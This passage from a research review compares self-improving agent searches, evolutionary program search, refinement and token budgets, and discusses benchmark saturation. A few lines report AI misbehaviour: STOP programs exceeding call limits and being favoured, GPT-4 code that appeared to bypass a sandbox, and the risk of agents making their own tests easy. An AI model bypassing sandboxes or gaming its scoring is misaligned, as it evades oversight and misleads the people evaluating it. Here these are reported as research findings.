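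On each task, Organon could make up to 100 candidates. It first changed its own procedure after a median of four and made a median of 11 changes. When these changes seemed to help depended on the problem:

- On seven tasks, no candidate beat the starting program until Organon had changed its procedure. The early failures had systematic causes. On several programming-contest problems, for instance, the models rewrote too much of a program that already worked.
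- On seven others, the first few candidates brought small gains, and most of the improvement came later.
- On the remaining seven, the starting program was weak and ordinary search improved it quickly. In a circle-packing problem, the first eight candidates raised the score from 0.96 to 2.615, and all the later work raised it only to 2.635.

Organon was most useful in the first group when it found out why its candidates were failing. In one contest problem, it counted that edits of 20 to 140 lines had improved the parent candidate in 24 of 61 attempts, and larger edits in only 1 of 11, so it limited the size of edits. In another, it found that its rule for keeping candidates was reversed and had kept the five weakest. After the correction, it recovered a discarded candidate that became an ancestor of the winner.

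Ahmed and colleagues report that on 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70% of the improvement came after the system first changed its search procedure. This is weak evidence that the changes caused the improvement. If a search first changes its procedure after four of its 100 candidates, it makes 96% of its attempts afterwards, so most of its progress would probably come after the change even if the change had no effect. Ahmed and colleagues also ran each task only once, and they do not claim to have measured the effect of individual changes.

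The comparison with other searches is somewhat better evidence. Organon scored highest on all ten programming-contest problems, averaging 20.5% above EvoX, which can revise only certain parts of its search strategy. Organon also won three of four tasks on speeding up programs for graphics chips, but only one of three mathematical problems. The searches mainly used the same model and had the same limit on candidates. However, Organon also uses model calls to analyse and revise its own search, and the limit does not count those calls.

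Each new task starts from the original Organon, so its improvements cannot accumulate across tasks. Ahmed and colleagues propose carrying them over as future work. Their experiments also don't test whether Organon's later changes were better than its earlier ones, as they would have to be if its self-improvement were accelerating.

### What stays fixed

All four systems can rewrite some of the process that produces improvements, or at least the agent that might later run it, but none can rewrite the whole process.

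| System | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver | Model weights, tasks, scoring |
| DGM-Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Model weights, tasks, scoring, number of rounds, choice of parents |
| AIDE² (main run) | The research agent | Model weights, tasks, scoring, rule for keeping agents, the agent that proposes rewrites |
| Organon | The search procedure, tools, memory and instructions | Model weights, task, official scoring, number of candidates |

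There are good reasons to keep the scoring and the budget fixed. At first, Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce STOP's limits on model calls. Most programs stayed within the limits, but those that exceeded them scored better, so the search favoured them. GPT-4 also wrote code that appeared to bypass a sandbox in 0.42% of 10,000 proposed improvements. Adding a warning did not reduce the rate.

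The choice of parents is less risky to change. In a side experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In all five runs, the agents soon wrote a variant of UCB1 (the rule AIDE₈₅ uses to choose strategies) with a bonus for agents that had few children. The median score, averaged over paper review and robotics, was 0.491 with the agents' rules, 0.428 with random choice and 0.532 with the hand-written rule. None of the differences was statistically significant. The agents could write sensible rules, but they kept adding bonuses and adjustments, and the results did not surpass the simpler hand-written rule.

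The model's fixed weights may be a more serious limit. A better meta agent can make better use of the model, but it still depends on that model for ideas and code. STOP's opposite results with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 show how much the choice of model can matter.

### Is the search open-ended?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call their search open-ended mainly because it keeps an archive and can branch from any agent in it. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a stricter definition. It involves a system that produces a series of things, such as agents or designs, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

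- **Novelty:** For every t and every later item T, there is a still later item T′ that is harder to predict, so that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** Seeing more of the series makes any later item easier to predict, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

E stands for the average over chance. A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition because an observer who has learned the pattern of the noise has nothing more to learn. One that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition because the earlier channels don't help predict the next.

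Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer and the time period. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse could not learn from it and a far more knowledgeable alien would find nothing new. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions only up to some point in time, and infinitely open-ended if it always does.

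Suppose the observer is a programmer who tries to predict what each new agent in a search will be able to do. Early in the search, new tools and strategies may surprise the programmer but make sense given the earlier agents. On a fixed benchmark, though, scores cannot exceed 100% and the tasks reward only a limited range of skills, so the surprises should eventually stop. The search is then finitely open-ended at most. Consistent with this, DGM-Hyperagents stopped improving much within a few hundred rounds. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest the fixed tasks and scoring may be the reason.

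The conclusion could change if the programmer tried to predict the agents' code instead, because a search can keep producing unfamiliar code long after its scores stop rising. If the changes in the code were arbitrary, earlier agents would not help the programmer predict them, and the search would fail the learnability condition. If the changes followed a pattern, the search might count as open-ended in this sense without producing better agents.

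A large supply of tasks only delays the point at which progress levels off. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks. Its gains in new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, because both the variety of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network were limited. Another system, POET, evolves simulated agents together with the terrain they have to cross. Its progress will also level off once the agents can cross every terrain the program can describe.

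Hughes and colleagues propose generating new tasks that stay difficult but learnable as the agent improves, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest the same for hyperagents. For software, each new task would also need reliable tests. If the agents wrote both the tasks and the tests, they could raise their scores by making both easy.

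## Does evolution beat sampling and refinement on the same budget?

The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run scored 50%, and the starting agent scored 20%. But the best agent writes up to three fixes for every task and submits one, whereas the starting agent writes only one, so the gap combines the effects of a better scaffold and more model use per task. A fairer test would let the starting agent make three attempts too and choose between them in the same way, but Zhang and colleagues did not include this test in their ablations.

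The extra attempts can explain only part of the gain. If the starting agent solves 20% of tasks on average, three independent attempts at each would solve at most 48.8% (1 − 0.8³), and in practice far fewer, because many tasks are beyond the agent and it can't always pick out a correct fix. In the winning lineage, the ancestor that gained the str_replace command scored 40.5%, and it retried a task only if its fix was empty or changed only test files. The later changes, including the two that introduced three attempts at every task, therefore account for about 10 of the 30 points gained.

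The same problem affects other evolved agents. In the mathematics-competition experiment by Gideoni and colleagues, an evolved scaffold could call the model up to ten times per question, so majority voting over ten answers was a fairer baseline than a single answer.

Budgets are easier to match when the search is for a solution to one problem, because the whole budget is then spent on that problem. Researchers can give evolution, best-of-N and refinement the same budget and compare the programs they produce. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons like this. But a budget can be measured in dollars, tokens, tested programs or hours, and methods that match on one measure may differ on another.

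### Evidence for evolution

In its 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind measured how much evolution contributed by comparing the full system with a version without it. That version gave the model the same initial program every time, instead of improved programs from the archive. With the same compute budget and three runs per version, the version without evolution did significantly worse on both matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size.

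The matrix multiplication result also shows why starting from improved programs might matter. The winning program differed from the initial one by 15 mutations, which changed its optimiser, its starting values and the function it minimised, among other things. A model that always starts from the initial program would have to make all those changes at once.

This is good evidence that building on earlier programs helps, but it doesn't show that an archive in particular helps, because the experiment didn't include a version that kept revising only its best program.

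Outside researchers can't run AlphaEvolve's own code, so they mostly study open-source systems such as Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) designed ShinkaEvolve to make evolution work with far fewer programs. It rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones and adapts how often it calls each of several language models. One test was to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. After 150 generations, at a cost of about $12, ShinkaEvolve slightly beat AlphaEvolve's total of 2.63586. That is very efficient for an evolutionary search, but a simpler method might have done as well.

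Some of the efficiency came from the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for this problem gives the best known total, suggests larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and names a suitable optimisation routine. Gideoni and colleagues reproduced the result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that just stated the problem. The simpler methods did slightly worse with the hints. But when the researchers added a function that computes the largest possible radii for given centres, independent sampling found the same packing within 1,000 samples. A fair comparison therefore has to control the information in the prompt as well as the budget.

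### Twenty dollars per problem

Gideoni and colleagues gave three methods the same bare prompts and $20 for each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper:

- **Random sampling** is best-of-N applied to complete programs.
- **Sequential sampling** writes programs in generations of 20. After the first generation, each prompt also contains three programs from the previous one, with their scores. It picks these at random from those that ran without errors, and after ten generations it starts afresh.
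- **ShinkaEvolve** ran for 500 to 800 generations, with some settings adjusted in its favour.

Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling on six. On two of the problems, all three methods found the same answer, so it is more informative to count the ties separately:

| Compared with ShinkaEvolve | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2 | 2 | 5 |
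| Sequential sampling | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Random sampling did somewhat worse than ShinkaEvolve, and sequential sampling did about equally well. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a lead of four problems to three is weak evidence that one method is better. Still, ShinkaEvolve has dozens of settings and an elaborate way of choosing parents, so one would expect it to beat a method that picks parents at random. Both simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can run many programs in parallel.

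The ranking of methods on a small budget may not hold on a larger one. On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, random and sequential sampling both found arrangements of 438 spheres with a $20 budget, and ShinkaEvolve found one of 402 with the same budget. AlphaEvolve found 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. None of the $20 searches came close, so their ranking is weak evidence about which method would do best with enough money to compete with the record.

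### Changing the problem instead of the search

On some problems, a better description of what to search for helped more than any search method. One of the nine problems concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which represents the function as a mixture of waves. Each has a distance from zero beyond which it is never negative, and the aim is to minimize the product of the two distances. AlphaEvolve searched for the coefficients of a short formula and lowered the best product from 0.3523 to 0.3521. All three methods in the $20 comparison reached the same value.

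Gideoni and colleagues then allowed the formula to have more terms and rescaled them to make the calculations more stable. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the result by about 0.004, about 20 times the improvement from search with the old formulation.

When they instead limited the circles in the packing problem to a radius of 0.1, all three methods got exactly the same total, 2.514. The search space limits how good a solution can be, and on problems like these even a simple search reaches that limit.

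A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to spend it on a mathematician who can reformulate the problem than on a more elaborate search. A search that could reformulate its own problem would be more valuable and more open-ended than any of the methods compared here. The ties are only weak evidence that these methods are equally good in general, because we can't tell which is best from problems on which they all reach the ceiling.

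### Limits on programs and on time

The same researchers compared the methods on ten ALE-Bench problems with a limit of 50 programs each, whatever the programs cost. Random and sequential sampling each beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. One possible reason is that ShinkaEvolve sometimes edits part of a program instead of rewriting it, which may be too slow with only 50 attempts. Another is that it builds on one program after another and may follow a poor early idea for too long.

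In ten machine-learning competitions, each method was limited to 24 hours on one graphics processor per competition. Two simple methods were compared with AIDE, a search method which builds a tree of programs and was designed for this kind of work. Sequential sampling beat AIDE on six competitions, but random sampling beat it on only two. Almost no program ran without errors at first, so the researchers had to let both simple methods debug each one until it worked, which means that even the version without evolution depended on some refinement.

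### Counting every token

Giving each search the same number of programs doesn't account for how many tokens each program takes to write. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead gave each search 600,000 tokens per problem, counting every token the model read or wrote, including its reasoning. That is about $4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper used all 40 ALE-Bench problems, such as planning a route for a camera car. These problems have no known exact solution, so a program can nearly always be improved. Each search could test its programs on five public cases, and hidden cases determined the final score.

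The main refinement method, independent refinement, makes many short attempts. In each, the model writes a new program from the problem statement, revises it using its scores and error messages, and stops after six versions. FlashEvolve, the researchers' own method, starts most later attempts from the best program so far. It ends an attempt early if progress stalls. When an attempt fails to beat the best program, the next one has to use a substantially different algorithm.

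Xu and colleagues adapted ShinkaEvolve to the same conditions and ran it with its default settings. The table gives average scores over three runs and the tokens per program, calculated from the budget.

| Search | Programs tested per problem | Tokens per program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent refinement | 54 | 11,000 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 15,000 | 1542 |
| Sequential refinement (one long chain) | 36 | 17,000 | 1458 |
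| AIDE (reimplemented) | 47 | 13,000 | 1429 |
| Best-of-N | 96 | 6,000 | 1426 |
| ShinkaEvolve port | 27 | 22,000 | 1402 |

Independent refinement beat best-of-N by 133 points and the port by 158, while FlashEvolve beat them by 116 and 140. All four differences are statistically significant. The 18-point difference between independent refinement and FlashEvolve is not, so FlashEvolve's extra rules added no measurable benefit. In a separate comparison with five runs each, runs that started from the best program scored 41 points higher than runs that started from the problem statement, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

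In another set of runs, a port of OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, finished about 200 points below both refinement methods. A more flexible search, which can either write a new program or refine an old one at each step, did no better than independent refinement.

### Why archived programs are expensive

The port tested fewer than a third as many programs as best-of-N because it used about 22,000 tokens per program, compared with 6,000 for best-of-N. Most of the difference comes from what the model reads. Suppose a problem statement takes 2,000 tokens and a program takes 3,000. Ignoring reasoning, best-of-N reads the statement and writes a program, which takes 5,000 tokens. An evolutionary search may also show the model a parent and three other programs from the archive, so each new program takes 2,000 + 4 × 3,000 + 3,000 = 17,000 tokens. With 600,000 tokens, best-of-N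 can write 120 programs and the evolutionary search can write 35.

In the port, archived programs other than the parent filled 46% of each prompt that asked for a change, and 20% of these prompts produced no program that the search could test. The port also needed a working program to start from, and generating one used 279,000 tokens on one problem, nearly half the budget.

The extra tokens per program would be worthwhile if archived programs led to much better new ones. Xu and colleagues checked this by giving the port 1.2 million tokens, twice FlashEvolve's 600,000. The port then tested 47 programs to FlashEvolve's 39 but still scored 108 points lower, so it also gained less from each program.

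However, matching tokens puts the port at a disadvantage, because it gets the smallest budget in dollars. Model providers charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads, and most of the tokens best-of-N uses are written. On a subset of ten problems, 600,000 tokens cost about $6.10 for best-of-N, $4.40 for FlashEvolve and $3.60 for a version of the port. With 1.2 million tokens, or roughly $7, the port scored about 1504, compared with 1456 for best-of-N and 1612 for FlashEvolve in the same set of runs. With a similar dollar budget, the port would probably have matched best-of-N or done slightly better, but refinement would still have beaten it.

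### How firm is the lead of refinement?

Refinement's lead over the port is better supported than its lead over best-of-N. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on CO-Bench, a set of 36 combinatorial problems, and on ten recent contests that the model had probably not seen in training. FlashEvolve significantly beat the port on both. It also scored higher than best-of-N on both, but neither difference was significant. Scores on the recent contests are percentages of the best result any of the six searches achieved on the same test case. Best-of-N averaged 75.2%, independent refinement 73.2%, and one long chain of refinement 65.2%.

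The gaps between methods also depended on the model. With GPT-5.2, independent refinement beat best-of-N by 78 points, but with Gemini 3 Flash all five searches finished within 42 points of each other. The researchers did not run the port with either model.

Some of FlashEvolve's lead over best-of-N may also come from tuning. It led by 260 points on the ten ALE-Bench problems the researchers used to develop it, but by 67 on the other 30, where the lead was not statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results from ALE-Bench, CO-Bench and the recent contests, the lead remained significant even without the ten development problems.

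Building on the best program can fail, as it did on one contest problem where FlashEvolve scored zero in 9 of 18 runs. In those runs, neither the first program nor any later one passed a public case. They all tied, so the first remained the "best", and every attempt that built on it ended after two failed revisions. With five public cases, FlashEvolve averaged 625 on this problem, compared with 1159 for the ShinkaEvolve port, 1433 for independent refinement and 1970 for a single long chain. Keeping several programs can protect a search against a bad start, but so can starting again or revising for longer.

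### Reconciling the two studies

Both studies found that ShinkaEvolve has no clear advantage over simpler methods at these budgets, but they seem to disagree about how well best-of-N does. In Gideoni and colleagues' ALE-Bench test, best-of-N clearly beat ShinkaEvolve with the same number of programs. In Xu and colleagues' test, best-of-N led the port by only 24 points, despite having more than three times as many programs. It is hard to say which result is more typical, because the studies used different models, prompts and versions of ShinkaEvolve, and the first covered only ten problems.

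The price of archived programs doesn't explain both results. In the $20 mathematical searches, a program from ShinkaEvolve cost slightly less than one from the simple methods, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve used cheaper models to write some of its programs. It still did not beat the simple methods, which suggests that its way of choosing and combining programs helped little on those problems.

Letting the model inherit earlier programs and their results often helps, but there is much less evidence that it needs a large archive and a careful rule for choosing parents. Sequential sampling, which puts earlier programs in the prompt and asks for new ones, generally did better than random sampling in tests by Gideoni and colleagues. They acknowledge that it is a simple form of evolution without selection by score. Refinement also beat best-of-N on ALE-Bench, and the AlphaEvolve ablation likewise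 suggests that inheritance is useful.

The detail of the feedback may matter more. When Xu and colleagues removed error messages and individual test results, the share of partly failing programs that independent refinement fully repaired in the next revision fell from 52% to 36%. Final scores also fell slightly, but not significantly.

Both studies used small budgets, and an archive might become useful only after simpler methods stop improving. The port was still improving at the end, gaining 54 points when its budget doubled. But refinement was improving too. On ten of the problems, FlashEvolve gained 115 points when its budget tripled to 1.8 million tokens.

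### Hundreds of dollars per problem

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison at a much higher cost. Its agents write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The most elaborate agent attempted 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each.

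The basic agent runs independent copies of a refinement loop. In each copy, the model edits an incomplete proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. After a while, it leaves a comment about what it has learned and continues from there.

The evolutionary agents instead share an archive of incomplete proofs. A proof is either complete or not, so the incomplete ones have no natural score to select by. A cheaper model compares them with one another for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system turns these comparisons into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess, and uses them to choose which proofs to show the agents next.

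The researchers tested the agent on the nine solved problems with evolution, with AlphaProof (a separate system that can fill gaps in a proof), with both, and with neither. The basic agent, which had neither, solved all nine. The version with both was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems but roughly twice as expensive on the rest.

The two versions that had AlphaProof give the most useful comparison for evolution, since they differ only in whether they evolve proofs. The evolutionary version was cheaper on the same two problems. This is some of the best evidence that evolution can be worth its cost on hard problems, and it qualifies Gideoni and colleagues' view that their findings probably hold at much larger budgets.

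This evidence is still limited. The most elaborate agent had already solved all nine problems, which favours that agent, and there may be other problems that only the basic agent would have solved. Costs also varied widely from run to run, and the evolutionary versions made only ten attempts per problem.

The value of evolution may also shrink as models improve. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the elaborate agent because simple loops did poorly on competition problems when they planned the project. They later tested such a loop, the basic agent, with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. With smaller models, it solved none of the nine problems. The researchers expect evolution's remaining advantage to shrink.

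### Better evolutionary searches

ShinkaEvolve may be a poor representative of evolution, since several newer systems have beaten it. *AdaEvolve* (2026) describes a search that keeps several separate populations of programs and gives more of the budget to those that have recently improved. If all of them stall, a model analyzes the failures and suggests a new approach.

On Frontier-CS, a set of 172 open-ended programming problems, each search method could make 50 calls to GPT-5. AdaEvolve averaged 61.3 points, ahead of OpenEvolve (50.8), ShinkaEvolve (47.8) and GEPA (43.0). A single call to GPT-5 averaged 20.6, but a fair test would have compared evolution with the best of 50 independent calls, or with 50 calls spent on refinement. Methods that make the same number of calls can also use different numbers of tokens.

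Its ablations suggest that the suggestions for new approaches helped most. Without them, the average total in the circle-packing problem fell from 2.629 to 2.521. The benefit of adapting the amount of exploration is less certain. For each population, the system tracks a signal G, an average of recent squared improvements, and explores with probability

I = 0.1 + 0.6 / (1 + √G),

leaving out a tiny constant. If the population isn't improving, G is close to zero and the probability is close to 70%. Even if every new program were 10% better than the last best one, G would approach only 0.01, and the probability would still be about 65%. Under this formula, the search therefore explores about two-thirds of the time almost regardless of its progress. The version without adaptation explored only 30% of the time and did worse, but the reason may be that it explored less, not that it failed to adapt.

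*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports a similar advantage for another evolutionary system, which outperformed OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. Such results show that the design of an evolutionary search matters, but not that the better designs would also beat refinement.

*Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared evolution with sampling. The method combines parts of earlier answers and breaks the problem into smaller goals that it can check separately. A partial answer earns credit for the goals it meets, which gives the search more information than a pass or fail. Adding the method to ShinkaEvolve raised ShinkaEvolve's average total in the circle-packing problem from 2.478 to 2.623 with the same budget.

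It also beat majority voting with equal compute on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with three small Qwen3 models.

| Method | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights | 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 26.3 | 24.9 | 28.3 |
| Majority voting | 27.8 | 26.3 | 29.4 |
| Tree search | 30.6 | 30.3 | 34.0 |
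| Bidirectional evolutionary search | 31.9 | 33.1 | 37.1 |

Majority voting is a weak baseline here, as it would be for bug fixes. Best-of-N with tests written by the model would have been a stronger one. The evolutionary search's lead over tree search, which builds answers step by step and has the model judge each step, is more informative but smaller. On the AIME mathematics questions, where voting works well, the evolutionary search beat voting by only 1 to 3 points.

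Better checking may also account for much of the gain. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, the researchers used the search to produce examples for training a model. The benefit largely disappeared when they removed the smaller goals but kept the evolution, and it shrank less when they did the reverse.

### Evolving agents instead of solutions

All of these comparisons except the AIME scaffold experiment involve searching for a solution to a particular problem. Searching for an agent has different costs. Zhang and colleagues spent about $350 to test one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks, so including a few archived programs in the prompt would add very little to the cost of a candidate. Best-of-N also loses its main advantage, cheap candidates, because each agent is expensive to test even if it is cheap to write. An archive should therefore be more likely to justify its cost here than on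 ALE-Bench, provided that it leads to better agents.

Xu, Han and colleagues' study also contains some indirect evidence that searching for an agent can be worthwhile. They tested their methods under the conditions of the AIDE² experiments, with Gemini 3 Flash and $5 for each of ten ALE-Bench problems. Independent refinement scored 1566 and FlashEvolve scored 1480. AIDE₈₅, the final agent from the AIDE² search, had scored 1790. The standard errors are 51 points for independent refinement and 9 for AIDE₈₅, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap between them. AIDE₈₅ also had to cover the cost of running its programs from its $5, which the other methods could spend entirely on model calls.

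An automated search over agents thus found a better way to spend $5 on a problem than the refinement methods that people had designed. But the $5 excludes the eight-day search that produced AIDE₈₅, and whether that search is worth its cost depends on how many problems the agent goes on to solve. The result also doesn't support keeping an archive of varied parents, because AIDE² always edited its best agent and so was itself a form of refinement, applied to agents.

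A direct test for coding agents would give three searches the same number of agent evaluations. One would make independent changes to the starting agent, one would keep revising the best agent so far, and one would choose which agents to modify from an archive of earlier ones. The test would then compare the best agent from each search on new tasks, with the same number of tokens per task. On SWE-bench, the comparison should also include the starting agent with three attempts at each task.

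## When is it better to evolve the agent than to use or train a stronger model?

A search over agents costs money once, while a more expensive model, longer reasoning or more attempts add to the cost of every task. The choice depends on how many tasks the agent will do and how soon a better model will make the agent's scaffold unnecessary.

### The break-even number of tasks

Suppose a search costs F dollars and produces an agent that costs c₁ per task. Without the search, the developer could get results of the same quality for c₂ per task, for example by using a more expensive model. After N tasks, the evolved agent has cost F + c₁N and the alternative has cost c₂N. The two are equal when

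N = F / (c₂ − c₁).

A $20,000 search that saves $2 per task pays for itself after 10,000 tasks. If the evolved agent costs as much to run as the alternative, the search never pays for itself.

Most of F usually goes on testing agents. Suppose the search makes m task attempts, each costing about as much as the alternative does per task, and the evolved agent saves a fraction s of that price. Then F ≈ mc₂, the saving per task is sc₂, and

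N ≈ m / s.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's search cost $22,000, enough for about 3,800 attempts at nearly $6 per task. If its best agent had halved the cost of later tasks, the search would have paid for itself after about 7,600 of them. Cheaper models would reduce the cost of the search but not this break-even number, because the saving on each later task would shrink in proportion.

### What AIDE² saves on each problem

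AIDE² suits this calculation because its agents have a fixed dollar budget. The table compares them with ALE-Agent, which people at Sakana AI designed, on ALE-Bench Lite, the official ten-problem subset of ALE-Bench. The full version of ALE-Agent goes through about a thousand generations of programs per problem.

| Agent | Model | Cost per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ (start) | Gemini 3 Flash | $5 | 1536 |
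| AIDE₈₅ (evolved) | Gemini 3 Flash | $5 | 1790 |
| AIDE₈₅ (evolved) | Gemini 3 Flash | $20 | 1858 |
| AIDE₀ (start) | Claude Fable 5 | $20 | 1796 |
| ALE-Agent, cheaper version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $11 | 1264 |
| ALE-Agent, full version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $100 | 1879 |

AIDE₈₅ came within 89 points of the full ALE-Agent for a twentieth of the price. This comparison is rough because the two agents used different models, and Gemini 3 Flash is newer. The starting agent with Claude Fable 5 is a closer comparison. It scored about the same as AIDE₈₅ with the cheaper model but had four times the budget, so the evolved scaffold saved up to $15 per problem.

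*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* does not give the total cost of the search. If grading each of its 100 agents had taken 30 runs at $5 each, the bill would have been $15,000, plus the cost of writing the agents. A saving of $15 per problem would recover that $15,000 after 1,000 problems, or after about 160 when compared with the full ALE-Agent, if the lower score were acceptable. Someone with ten such problems would do better to buy the stronger model, while a company that optimises code every day could recover the cost within months.

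The table also shows that evolution added 254 points with the budget held at $5 per problem, whereas raising the evolved agent's budget from $5 to $20 added 68. A developer can combine evolution with a larger budget and a stronger model. Xu and colleagues' study of token budgets lists scores of up to 2121 for the AIDE² agents with stronger models and at most $20 per problem. The evolved agent outscored the starting agent with every model, so the top score must be the evolved agent's.

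### Searches that rarely paid for themselves

The best-known estimate of a break-even point is much less encouraging. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, repeated the approach of *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* with GPT-4o as the meta agent and GPT-3.5 inside the agents it designed. Each search began with seven hand-designed agents and added 30 new ones. The researchers varied what the meta agent saw before writing each design:

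- **Cumulative:** all earlier agents, as in the original system
- **Parallel:** only the seven hand-designed agents, so that each new design was independent
- **Evolutionary:** the seven best agents so far

The table gives average scores over three runs on held-out questions.

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
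| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |

Since the agents differ in quality, El and colleagues compared the cost of each correct answer. If the hand-designed agent costs c₀ per question and gets a share p₀ right, a correct answer costs c₀/p₀. For a new agent that costs c₁ and gets p₁ right, the cost including the search is (F + c₁N)/(p₁N). The two are equal when

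N = F / (c₀p₁/p₀ − c₁).

On MMLU, the parallel search raised the score by a factor of 1.08, so its agent could pay off only if it cost less than 8% more per question. On MGSM, an agent could cost up to 35% more. The agents found by search generally made more model calls than the hand-designed ones, and these extra calls took up much of the allowed increase in cost.

El and colleagues found that only the parallel search, which ignores its own earlier designs, could recover its cost, and only on DROP and MMLU, after about 15,000 questions each. In every other case, the new agent's correct answers cost more even without counting the search, so no number of questions would have recovered the search's cost. The evolutionary searches scored about as well as the parallel search, but their agents cost more to run.

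We can't infer much from these results about how many tasks a current coding agent would need, because GPT-3.5 is old and each question took a single short answer. Cost per correct answer is a useful measure only if someone can recognise a wrong answer and pay for another attempt, and El and colleagues note that it best suits tasks with reliable checks. A user who can't check the answers may be willing to pay 50% more for an agent that is right more often. Even then, a search that rewards only the score will tend to produce agents that cost more per task.

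### Gains from scaffolds and gains from models

The obvious alternative to a search is to wait for the next model. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, tested about 85 of them on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop that gives the model a short prompt and one tool, the command line. SWE-bench uses the same loop for its own "Bash Only" comparison. Vals AI's September 2026 SWE-bench leaderboard also includes a few results with commercial scaffolds, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

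| Model | Scaffold | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | mini-SWE-agent | 97.0% | $1.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | mini-SWE-agent | 93.0% | $0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 |

Five successive versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 5, scored 76.4%, 78.2%, 82.0%, 88.6% and 97.0% with the minimal scaffold. Changing the scaffold around one model changed the score by 3 to 6 points. The more elaborate scaffolds scored lower but cost less. Claude Code did the tasks for about a third of the price of the minimal scaffold, so a good scaffold may now be worth more for the money it saves than for the extra tasks it helps solve.

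The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's search solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks in 2025. About 16 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 93% of the benchmark without any search, for four cents a task. The search cost $22,000, which would pay for 550,000 tasks at that price. Luna didn't exist when the search was run, but a developer today should try the best available models in a minimal scaffold before paying for a search.

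### Is SWE-bench Verified still informative?

Part of the rise in scores probably comes from memorization. A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 or so that OpenAI's reviewers found seriously flawed would score about 84%, but sixteen models on Vals AI's leaderboard scored higher.

Some may have guessed what the flawed tests required from the project's conventions. But OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which version of Django had introduced the setting.

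Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because the scores are so close to the maximum. A difference between 95% and 97% is not very informative, and a search that starts from 97% has almost no room to improve the score. The benchmark can still show that a scaffold makes a strong model much worse, or that one scaffold does the same work as another for less money.

Its intended successor, SWE-bench Pro, lasted no longer as a useful benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark. Some of these faults make tasks easier, because weak tests let incomplete fixes pass, so the share of broken tasks does not set a simple ceiling on scores. Public benchmarks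 may therefore become unreliable within months, and a private set of recent tasks would be a better guide for anyone who wants to evolve an agent.

### How long an evolved scaffold stays useful

The break-even number of tasks is of little use without a time limit. If a search needs 10,000 tasks to recover its cost, and a better model makes the resulting scaffold obsolete after four months, the agent must do more than 80 tasks a day to break even.

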